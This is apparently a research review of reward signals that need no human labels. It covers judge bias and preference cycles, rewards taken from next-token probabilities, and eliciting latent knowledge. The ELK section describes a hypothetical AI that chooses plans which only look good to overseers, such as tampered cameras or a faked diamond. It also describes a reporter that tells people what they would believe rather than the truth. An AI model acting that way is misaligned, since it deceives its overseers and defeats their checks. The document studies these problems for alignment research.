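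Other recent results seem to conflict. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect, and revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it slightly, so hiding names does not remove the bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference in blind tests, but judges gave higher scores to anything labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true.

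The difference may come from what the models judged. Chae and colleagues had models judge selections instead of written text, which removed any familiar style, whereas a medical answer keeps its style even when its author's name is hidden. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found that writing style and the judge's post-training data affect self-preference. Using another developer's model as the judge avoids direct self-preference but may introduce other biases. Studies reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favour models from their own family, even with a rubric, and models that behave similarly to them.

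This bias may matter less in training than the preference for formatting. If all the candidate responses come from one policy, a judge that favours that policy's writing may raise all their scores by a similar amount. But a judge that favours markdown will give higher scores to the responses that use more of it, so training will reinforce the use of markdown.

### Preference cycles

A judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward model can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score higher than itself. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) expresses this as a sum of score differences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference with probability 0.7 corresponds to a score difference of 0.85. Three such differences around a cycle would add up to 2.54, but a reward model's score differences around any cycle must add up to zero. The best a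 reward model can do is give all three responses the same score, which loses all three of the judge's preferences.

*Voting with the Graph* found cycles in 5.0% of sets of four responses for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found such contradictions in 4.0% of cases when the three models being compared clearly differed in quality and 8.5% when they were similar. Yu and colleagues report a far higher figure for Qwen2.5-Max, 68%, but it is not comparable because it measures the share of responses that were part of any cycle when many models competed.

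One fix is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts and ignore those verdicts. Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, but D beats A. Wins minus losses come to 1 for A and B, and −1 for C and D. Dropping only D's win over A leaves a consistent ranking, with scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2 for A, B, C and D. *Voting with the Graph* uses a fast approximation of this method. Qwen3-14B scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard when trained with this reward, compared with 51.6 when trained with ordinary win rates, a modest gain given that results varied by about a point between runs.

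Developers can also reduce contradictions by changing how they train the judge or process its outputs. Wang and colleagues added up the judge's probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner, which cut contradictions from 15.2% to 4.4%. Most of the original contradictions involved ties, such as calling A equal to B and B equal to C but preferring A to C. Yu and colleagues removed cyclic verdicts from a judge's training data. The judge's rate of cycles fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, but its agreement with people rose by only 0.6 points.

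Zhang, Yin and Wan (2024) applied the idea to a model's own labels in *ContraSolver*. They used DPO to train Llama-2-7B-Chat to continue film reviews positively, with no human labels. The model succeeded 52.7% of the time before training, 79.5% after training on a random selection of its own labels, and 87.2% after training on labels chosen to resolve its contradictions.

Removing cycles does not correct a consistent bias, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle. A more consistent judge can also be less accurate. In *Voting with the Graph*, the prompt with the fewest cycles (2.3%) had an accuracy of 76.8%, while the one with the most (6.7%) reached 85.7%. The first prompt was more cautious and produced more ties, which left fewer verdicts that could contradict one another.

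### Can a prompted judge replace a trained reward model?

*Voting with the Graph* directly compares different sources of reward for training Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts from real conversations. The model scored 49.2 on Arena-Hard before training and 50.0 after training against Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on 40 million preference pairs. It reached 51.9 when trained with pairwise verdicts from a prompted Qwen3-32B, and 52.5 when cycles were removed from those verdicts.

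A prompted judge can therefore provide a useful reward without a reward model trained for the purpose, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The runs appear to have used different reinforcement learning algorithms, which could explain part of the gap. GPT-4.1 graded the final responses, so the prompted judge may also have benefited if the two models rate the same kind of writing highly. Qwen3-32B had already been post-trained, so its judgements may depend heavily on earlier preference data.

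## Can a reward be calculated from a model's next-token probabilities?

Researchers can calculate a score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to a response, without prompting a judge to generate a verdict. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that every model trained on next-token prediction already contains a reward function, which they call the endogenous reward, and that extracting it can replace the reward-modelling stage. The method requires access to the model's logits, but no preference labels or further training.

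### Working out a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that maximises a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. For example, if a commuter usually takes a longer road with less traffic, the commuter probably cares more about time than distance.

Many different rewards can explain the same expert behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with anything the expert does. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning narrows the choice by assuming that the expert maximises reward plus α times the entropy (randomness) of its choices. Such an expert takes better actions more often, so the relative frequency of two actions indicates how much better one is than the other.

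In the version for text, the expert is whoever wrote the training data. The state s is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action a is the next token, and adding a to s gives the next state, s′. Two equations define how good each choice is:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = α log( sum over all tokens a of e^(Q(s, a)/α) )

Here r(s, a) is the reward for one token. Q, the soft Q-function, adds the value of everything that an optimal writer could still achieve afterwards. V is the value of a state before the writer has chosen a token, and it is zero once the response has ended. With the variety bonus, the best policy chooses each token with this probability:

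π(a | s) = e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

When α is 1, this is the softmax function, which language models use to turn logits into probabilities. The logits take the place of Q.

Li and colleagues prove that this is more than a resemblance. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that makes the following difference as large as possible:

(average total reward of the expert's texts) − (average V at the start of those texts)

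The second term is the most that any policy could achieve, including the bonus. By the first equation, the reward for each token is Q(s, a) − V(s′). The value at the start of a text equals the sum of V(s) − V(s′) over all its tokens, because the values in between cancel. Subtracting V(s) − V(s′) from the reward leaves Q(s, a) − V(s) for each token, which is α log π(a | s). The whole difference is therefore α times the log-probability of the expert's texts, and pretraining maximises this log-probability. The best possible logits for next-token prediction therefore also solve the inverse reinforcement learning problem. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) separately derived the same equivalence for supervised fine-tuning.

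### From logits to a score

To recover the reward from Q, Li and colleagues rearrange the first equation. The result is the inverse soft Bellman operator:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

Suppose α is 1 and the first token of a model's response can only be A or B, with logits of 2 and 1. V at the prompt is log(e^2 + e^1), or 2.313, and the probability of A is 0.73. After A, the last token is one of two options, each with a logit of 0, so V there is log 2, or 0.693. The reward for A is its logit minus this V, or 2 − 0.693 = 1.307. The last token has a reward of 0, so the whole response has a reward of 1.307.

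The token reward can also be written in terms of probability:

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

When we add this up over a response, the V(s′) subtracted for one token comes back as the V(s) of the next. For a response y to a prompt x, only the first value is left:

total reward = α log π(y | x) + V(x)

In the example, the log-probability of the response is −1.006 and V(x) is 2.313, so their sum is again 1.307. V(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when responses to that prompt are compared, as log Z(x) does in DPO. The endogenous reward therefore ranks these responses by the probability the model assigns them.

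### Short answers have an advantage

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so adding a token can never raise a response's total log-probability. A response of 10 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a log-probability of −1.05, and a response of 30 such tokens has −3.16. Although every token in both responses has the same probability, under the Bradley-Terry model the difference of 2.11 implies an 89% chance that the shorter response is better. If the score leaves out the marker that ends a response, an answer cut off in the middle can never score lower than the complete answer. Including the marker helps because a model usually gives a low probability to stopping in mid-sentence, but short complete answers still have an advantage.

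*Beyond Imitation* tests this score as a training reward. The researchers fine-tuned four base models on 100,000 demonstrations, then applied reinforcement learning with the fine-tuned model's log-probability as the reward. GPT-4o compared the resulting models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. The new models won 44.5% to 50.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and 40.3% to 48.1% on Arena-Hard, so the extra training mostly made them worse.

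One remedy is to divide the total log-probability by the number of tokens. Both responses in the example then score −0.105. But a policy can raise its average by adding text that is easy to predict. For example, an answer of 10 tokens with probability 0.5 each has an average log-probability of −0.69. Adding 30 tokens of boilerplate with probability 0.99 each raises the average to −0.18, even though the answer is no better. The average is also a different quantity from the one in the proof.

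A better remedy in *Beyond Imitation* was to subtract a baseline, the log-probability that the same model had assigned halfway through fine-tuning. This raised AlpacaEval win rates to between 57.3% and 66.7%. The resulting score resembles DPO's implicit reward, since it measures how much training changed a response's probability. It can also locate some mistakes. In one problem, a worker earned 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime, and the researchers changed a correct solution to use 2.2. The first digit of the wrong number received a low reward, while most other tokens' rewards barely changed. But the baseline works only because the model has just trained on demonstrations, so this reward does not come from pretraining alone.

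Prompting can also help. An instruction to answer in detail makes long responses more probable relative to short ones, and Li and colleagues found that instructions describing a professional field shifted the rankings towards that field's preferences. But each extra token still lowers a response's log-probability. In the example above, the instruction would need to raise the longer response's log-probability by more than 2.11 relative to the shorter one's.

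### Who is the expert?

The equivalence with inverse reinforcement learning holds for training text of any quality. Any policy that gives every token some probability is optimal for the reward that equals α times each token's log-probability under that policy. A model trained on spam would also contain an endogenous reward, and spam would score highly on it.

To conclude that a reward that explains the text also rewards good answers, Li and colleagues assume that the expert's writing is optimal for the true reward, apart from the variety that the bonus allows. This is a reasonable approximation for carefully written demonstrations, but much less plausible for web text, which includes advertising, jokes and common errors. If 60% of writers gave the mistaken definition of opportunity cost and 40% the correct one, each always in the same words, a perfect next-token predictor would score the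 mistake 0.41 higher.

A correct answer can score lower than a mistaken one even when most writers know the correct one, because the score is for an exact string of tokens, not its meaning. Suppose 60% of writers give the correct definition, divided equally among six wordings, and 40% give the mistaken one, divided equally between two. Each correct wording has a probability of 0.1 and each mistaken wording 0.2, so both mistaken wordings score higher than any correct one.

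In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call the general problem "mimetic bias", meaning that the reward measures how likely a reasoning step is, whether or not it is valid. Li and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a model could reward itself for false or harmful outputs that fit the patterns it has learned, and suggest occasional corrections from people or a rule-based check.

### Do the logits determine the reward for each token?

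Adding the same number to all the logits at one state leaves every probability unchanged. In the earlier example, suppose both final tokens had logits of 5 instead of 0. Each would still have a probability of 0.5, so the pretraining loss would be the same. But V at that state would rise to 5.693. The reward for A would fall from 1.307 to −3.693, and the reward for the final token would rise from 0 to 5. The total would still be 1.307.

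Next-token prediction therefore determines how the total rewards of responses to the same prompt compare, but not how each total is divided among tokens. A trained network has particular logits that can be put into the formula, but the training text gives no reason to prefer them to shifted ones. These shifts do not change which policy is best, as long as the rewards are simply added up.

In their experiments, however, Li and colleagues gave the rewards of earlier tokens more weight in the sum, reasoning that these tokens influence everything that follows. For one benchmark, they multiplied the weight by 0.95 at each token. With the shifted logits, the example response then scores −3.693 + 0.95 × 5 = 1.057, while with the original logits it still scores 1.307. Two models with identical probabilities can thus give the same response different scores. Chen and colleagues discount V(s′) in their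 formula for the token reward, which would make the values cancel again.

Discounting reduces the advantage of short answers. With a factor of 0.93, and leaving the V terms aside, the responses of 10 and 30 tokens score −0.78 and −1.33, a much smaller gap than before. But discounting also makes the score depend heavily on how a response begins. With a factor of 0.95, the first 14 tokens carry more than half of the total weight, however long the response is. *Beyond Imitation* found that its method worked best with no discount, and that keeping the V terms in the reward lowered its win rates on AlpacaEval by 1.8 to 7.1 points.

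### What does Theorem 1 guarantee?

Li and colleagues give a bound on how far the endogenous reward can depart from the true one. Both rewards imply a probability, under the Bradley-Terry model, that one response is better than another. Theorem 1 states that these two probabilities differ by at most

α × H × ε / 2

where H is the number of tokens in a response. The error ε is the largest gap between the model's log-probability and the expert's, for any token in any context.

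For 500-token responses with α = 1 and ε = 0.01, meaning the model's probabilities are all within about 1% of the expert's, the bound is 2.5. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. Lowering it to 0.1 requires an ε of 0.0004 or less. In practice, ε is probably much larger than 0.01, because it depends on the worst case. If the expert gives a rare token a probability of one in a million and the model gives it two in a million, ε is at least 0.69 and the bound is at least 173.

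A smaller α lowers the bound but also pushes the preferences toward 50%, where neither response is preferred. With α at 0.01, the bound in the first example is 0.025, but the preference for the 10-token response over the 30-token one falls from 89% to 50.5%.

A loose bound does not show that the reward is bad, because errors on different tokens may cancel. But even a perfect model, with ε at zero, would only reproduce preferences based on how likely the expert was to write each response, so it would still favour the 10-token answer. A second theorem, about policies trained on the endogenous reward, relies on the same assumption about the expert.

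### The results on RM-Bench

The main test of the endogenous reward used RM-Bench (*RM-Bench*, 2024), a benchmark of about 1,330 prompts that checks whether reward models score responses on content or style. Each prompt has three good and three bad responses, and each set of three has one concise response, one in detailed plain text and one in detailed markdown (*AdaJudge*, 2026). Comparing every good response with every bad one gives nine pairs per prompt. A pair is easy if the good response has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the bad response is more elaborate. A scorer that always preferred the more elaborate style would get every easy pair right and every hard pair wrong.

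Li and colleagues computed the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For comparison, they also prompted the same model to judge whether a response was good (verifier), to judge whether the second response was better than the first (pairwise), and to score a response from 1 to 10 (scoring). The table shows the percentage of pairs each method ranked correctly.

| Scorer | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
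|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 70.2 | 86.9 | 74.4 | 49.4 | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (trained) | 70.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (trained) | 69.5 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 |
| Verifier prompt | 64.6 | 70.7 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 |
| Pairwise prompt | 61.4 | 70.3 | 62.3 | 51.7 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 |
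| Scoring prompt | 44.2 | 57.7 | 43.8 | 57.7 | 42.7 | 29.8 | 15.5 | 75.5 |

The method used no preference labels, yet it matched the best trained model in the comparison, which is striking. Its 0.1-point lead is too small to mean much. Li and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.93 and a minimum weight of 0.03 on this benchmark, but 0.95 and no minimum on their other one. If they chose these settings by looking at the scores, that alone could explain the lead.

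The endogenous reward was strongest on chat, where it beat the best trained model by more than 13 points. It was only slightly better than guessing on mathematics and code. On hard pairs it was no better than guessing, and the verifier prompt scored 8.4 points higher.

It is also surprising that the score Li and colleagues tested did far better on easy pairs than on hard ones, much as the trained models did. Plain log-probability favours short responses, so it should have an advantage on hard pairs, where the good response is usually shorter. The discount may explain part of the gap. In a 500-token response, the first 49 tokens have about as much weight as the remaining 451, so a typical opening could matter more than length. Qwen's formatting tendencies could also contribute.

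Those habits come largely from post-training, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a post-trained model. The derivation of DPO implies that optimising a model for a reward under a KL penalty builds that reward into its log-probabilities. The good result could therefore partly reflect earlier preference labels. Testing the base version of Qwen2.5-7B would help show how much comes from pretraining. The published prompt template also places the response inside the user's message, so the score is not quite the probability that the assistant would give that response.

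### How do trained reward models score now?

The comparison with trained models soon went out of date, because *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) appeared days after the paper by Li and colleagues. It introduced a series of reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. The version built on Qwen3-8B averages 82.6 on RM-Bench and 70.1 on hard pairs, according to figures reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). Even the smallest Qwen3 version, with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 74.4. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 92.8 for the Llama 3.1 8B version and 91.5 for its own judging system, which uses Qwen3.5-27B.

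The best trained reward models score more than 20 points above the published result for the endogenous reward. The comparison is not entirely fair, since several of them use newer base models, which might also have a better endogenous reward. But the claim that the endogenous reward can outperform state-of-the-art reward models no longer holds on this benchmark. Their results also show that a large, well-chosen set of preference labels can greatly reduce the weakness on hard pairs.

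### Other tests of the endogenous reward

Li and colleagues also tested the endogenous reward on Multifaceted-Bench, in which each prompt comes with an instruction describing what a particular user wants. The endogenous reward ranked 59.3% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 56.9% for the pairwise prompt, 47.7% for the verifier and 34.4% for the scoring prompt. It came first on all five parts of the benchmark. Its margin over the pairwise prompt ranged from 0.3 points on UltraFeedback to 6.9 on conversations from Chatbot Arena. The verifier and the scoring prompt scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, so beating them shows little. The comparison included no trained reward models.

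*RMGAP*, which shares an author with *Generalist Reward Models*, gave a different result. Each of its test cases has a prompt and four responses in different styles, such as a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation for teenagers. Only one response suits the prompt. The table shows how often each method ranked a pair correctly and how often it picked the best of the four, which guessing would do 25% of the time.

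| Scorer | Pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (trained) | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, verifier prompt | 66.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, endogenous reward | 61.3% | 37.2% |

Here the verifier prompt beat the endogenous reward, although both used the same model as in the earlier tests. A newer model, Qwen3-8B, did not help the endogenous reward, which picked the best response 36.1% of the time. *RMGAP* used a simpler formula, a discounted sum of log-probabilities without the V terms, so this is not an exact replication. The verifier's score was its average log-probability of answering "YES", which preserves small differences between responses. The two benchmarks also differ in their prompts and data, and any of these differences could account for the reversal.

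As a baseline, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B with the endogenous reward. The model's success rate on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.2% to 53.9% with this reward and to 56.8% with a generative verifier. Their own method reached 65.2%, but that gain depends on information from outside the model's probabilities, because the method learned from sampled solutions that had passed a check of the final answer.

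### Comparing probabilities under two prompts

A response can have a low probability simply because it is long or uses unusual words. One way to remove most of this effect is to score the same response under two contrasting prompts and take the difference. Liu, Bai and colleagues, at Apple and Tsinghua University, use this idea in the labelling method mentioned earlier, which they call DLMA. For harmlessness, the positive prompt describes an AI "programmed to follow strict ethical guidelines and safety protocols". The negative prompt describes one "able to generate any kind of content". The score for a response y is

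log π(y | positive prompt, x) − log π(y | negative prompt, x)

Here is the calculation for two invented responses to the same question:

| Response | Log-probability, positive prompt | Log-probability, negative prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and careful | −40 | −46 | +6 |
| Short and careless | −25 | −24 | −1 |

The short response has the higher log-probability under either prompt, but the difference in log-probability between the prompts is 7 points higher for the careful response. Length still has some effect, since a longer response has more tokens whose probabilities can differ between the prompts, but a token that is equally likely under both adds nothing to the difference.

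The method depends on the hypothesis that a token that makes a response more harmless, for example, should be more likely after the positive prompt than after the negative one. Liu and colleagues assume that suitable prompts exist for any attribute, and acknowledge that it is hard to explain directly why the formula works. Someone must also choose the attribute and write the prompts. The score relies on the model having learned what text from a careful or a careless assistant looks like, whereas the endogenous reward treats the training text as a guide to what is good.

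Liu and colleagues began with Llama 2 models that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each model wrote one response under each prompt, and the score measured how much better the first response was. Their version of DPO then used that score as a target for the gap between the two responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, on questions from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the 7-billion-parameter DLMA model won 56% of comparisons with a model trained on AI feedback and lost 8%. It was about even with RLHF using human labels, winning 40% and losing 38%.

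Much of the benefit came from the contrasting prompts, though the score also helped. The full method won 53% of comparisons and lost 24% against a version that used the same prompt for both responses. It won 30% and lost 17% against a version that kept the contrasting prompts but left out the score, and the rest were ties. Llama 2 was a fairly weak judge, so a prompted judge based on a current model might be much harder to beat.

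*RLP* (2025) uses a similar difference to train reasoning during pretraining. The model writes a short thought before predicting the next token of an existing text, and the reward is how much the thought raises the log-probability of the token that follows. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is 0.92. Because the token comes from the text, the model can't earn this reward just by writing something it already considers likely.

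## What is eliciting latent knowledge, and can it be done without labels?

A language model may encode the correct answer in its activations, the numbers it computes between reading a text and predicting the next token, even when its token probabilities favour a common mistake. If researchers could read that answer from the activations, they could reward correct responses even when raters cannot tell which ones are correct. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) called this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in a December 2021 report.

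### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that operates the many sensors and moving parts of a vault guarding a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses camera footage and a planned sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people watch the predicted video and judge whether the outcome looks good. A second model learns to predict their judgements, much as a reward model does, and the AI searches for plans that score well.

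Some plans only look good. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or someone tampers with the camera, the video may look the same as if the diamond were safe, and people will rate it just as highly. But the predictor could hardly forecast the video correctly without also predicting the swap or the tampering, so the information people need is probably somewhere in its activations.

Christiano and colleagues propose adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train the reporter is on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, in the hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

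### Two reporters with the same training loss

This training could produce at least two different kinds of reporter. A direct translator translates the predictor's internal representation of what is happening into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
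|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | No | Stolen | Safe |

The two give the same answers in every situation that people can judge, so they have the same training loss, and more examples of the same kind cannot separate them. Adding the third situation to the training data would penalise the direct translator, because a person would label that situation "safe".

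Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that training would produce the direct translator anyway, since the predictor has already computed what is happening. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they look for counterexamples to each proposal. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get some of these cases wrong. But a reporter that simulates a very careful observer, who checks for every trick the operator could have thought of, would get them right and could still fail on a trick that no person would understand.

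The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for new proposals. Some proposals would test whether a reporter helped predict human judgements, which would suggest that it was simulating a human. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a human simulator passes the test because its workings are too scrambled to help predict people.

Direct translation may also be difficult in itself. The predictor might represent the world as a list of what is at each point in space, whereas people think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". Converting the first description into the second is easy in this example, but nobody has a general method for finding the right conversion inside a trained network.

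### From a reporter to a reward

If the reporter is a direct translator, developers could reward the AI for plans after which the reporter answers "yes" to the question "Is the diamond in the vault?", regardless of what the video shows. Christiano and colleagues argue that truthful answers to narrow, concrete questions like this one may be enough to define an acceptable goal even for a very capable AI.

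Suppose a language model writes a program with a security flaw that raters miss. A reward model trained on their labels would miss it too, but a reporter that drew on the language model's knowledge of the flaw could give the program a low reward. A human simulator would be no improvement, because it predicts what raters would think, as a reward model already does.

### Contrast-consistent search

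Because human labels record what people believe, they create the ambiguity between the two reporters. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), instead uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

CCS starts with a set of yes-no questions and turns each into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model reads both texts, and the researchers record its activations at the last token of each. These activations differ in at least two ways, because one text ends with "Yes" and the other with "No", and because one is true and the other is false. CCS relies on the difference in truth, so it first tries to remove the difference in wording by normalisation, which means subtracting the average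 activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and likewise for the "No" texts.

In this invented example, a single activation rises by 10 for "Yes" and falls by 10 for "No". It also rises by 1 if the text is true and falls by 1 if it is false.

| Text | True? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | Yes | 11 | 1 |
| Are cats mammals? No | No | −11 | −1 |
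| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | No | 9 | −1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | Yes | −9 | 1 |

The "Yes" texts average 10 and the "No" texts −10. After subtraction, only the part that depends on truth remains.

CCS then trains a linear probe, which multiplies each normalised activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Let p⁺ be the probability that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ the probability that the "No" text is true. The loss for one pair has two terms:

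consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5, so the confidence term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. Here is the loss for several probes on the question about cats:

| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
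| Confident and right | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Always undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Calls everything false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training rules out the last two probes but cannot distinguish between the first two, because swapping true and false everywhere leaves the loss unchanged. CCS can therefore sort answers into two groups without labels, but the loss does not determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues describe a possible way to identify the true group without labels, using conjunctions of statements, but in their tests they chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

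That choice uses very little information, but it can make a poor probe look better than it is. If a random probe is right 35% of the time, flipping its sign makes it right 65% of the time. A fair test therefore has to compare CCS with random probes whose signs have also been chosen with labels.

CCS answers a new question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85 and the answer is "Yes".

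### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets covering film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common sense. They used six language models but left one out of the averages because it had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets. The table shows average accuracy for the other five models together and for three of them individually. Calibration here means adjusting a model's threshold so that it gives each of the two answers half the time.

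| Method | Five models | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 62.8% | 53.2% | 55.4% | 76.8% |
| Model's own answers, calibrated | 67.2% | 56.0% | 58.8% | 80.4% |
| CCS | 71.2% | 61.7% | 71.5% | 82.1% |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% | 78.1% | 84.6% | 89.8% |

CCS beat the calibrated answers by four percentage points on average, and its accuracy varied about half as much between differently worded prompts. GPT-J is the most relevant case for this report's question because it is a base model. CCS was more accurate than GPT-J's own answers, but its accuracy of 61.7% is not far above guessing. The probe trained with labels reached 78.1% using the same activations, so they contained much more information than CCS found.

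Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting each prompt with several incorrectly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS applied to UnifiedQA stayed high, at 83.8%. UnifiedQA may have encoded the right answers while writing wrong ones, but a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may simply be due to the unusual prompt.

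A probe trained on one dataset often worked on others. CCS probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This suggests the probes were not just learning which label was more common in one dataset.

However, all these datasets had equal numbers of each answer, and CCS may depend on that. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that an unequal split can make the method fail. The normalisation step may be one reason. If the correct answer to every question were "Yes", every "Yes" text in the earlier example would have an activation of 11, and subtracting the average would remove the truth signal along with the effect of the word. Balancing a dataset requires knowing the answers, at least roughly, which a method without labels is supposed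 to avoid.

Readers also tended to draw stronger conclusions than the experiments supported, according to *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, an early commentary otherwise sympathetic to the research.

### Other features satisfy the loss too

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent in the way that CCS requires. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet the requirement perfectly. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question has an even number of words, and do the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero. That is lower than the loss of the confident and correct probe in the table, even though the word-count probe's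 outputs don't indicate which answer is true.

A second theorem shows that for any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives exactly those answers and has the same loss. The new probe replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on each question where the first probe's answer differs from the chosen one. This leaves the loss unchanged provided the confidence term treats probabilities near 0 and 1 alike. The original term did not, so Farquhar and colleagues corrected it.

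The theorems show which solutions the loss allows, but not which one training will find. For instance, a linear probe may be unable to count words from a model's activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on three models, including Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

In the simplest experiment, half the film-review prompts, chosen at random, ended with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". CCS and two other unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without these words, but adding them reduced accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

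This result is puzzling at first because both texts in a contrast pair end with the same word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would give them the same probability and have a high consistency loss. One possible explanation, from *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024), is that a model may also represent combinations of features, such as one that is active for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed". This combination is active for exactly one text in each pair, so a probe that uses it can have a low loss while sorting the reviews by the added word.

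A more realistic experiment added to each review a randomly chosen opinion from a fictional expert called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, did not do this when the prompt stated her opinion once, but showed a similar pattern when it gave the opinion five times in different words. The probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs, since checking whether the word attributed to her matched the label at the end could have produced the same result.

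In another experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's view. In its examples, she named the topic of a text correctly unless the topic was a company, and then she gave the wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer. Other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right one.

Random words rarely split a real dataset in half, so a developer might avoid the "Banana" problem by checking the data. Beliefs are harder to avoid, because representing what different political groups, cultures and well-known people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so more rules of logic might not exclude it. The beliefs of a typical human rater are one such set, so CCS could find the human simulator even though it uses no human labels.

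Burns has suggested that a model may have only a few truth-like features, in which case researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. The same concern applies to internal coherence maximization (ICM), a later method that searches for labels that fit together.

### How much does the consistency loss contribute?

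The original paper already contained evidence that the loss was less important than the contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues also tried a much older technique, principal component analysis (PCA). They subtracted the activations of each "No" text from those of the matching "Yes" text and found the direction along which these differences varied most. This direction classified answers with 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Another method, which looked for a direction that split the differences into two clusters, scored 70.2%.

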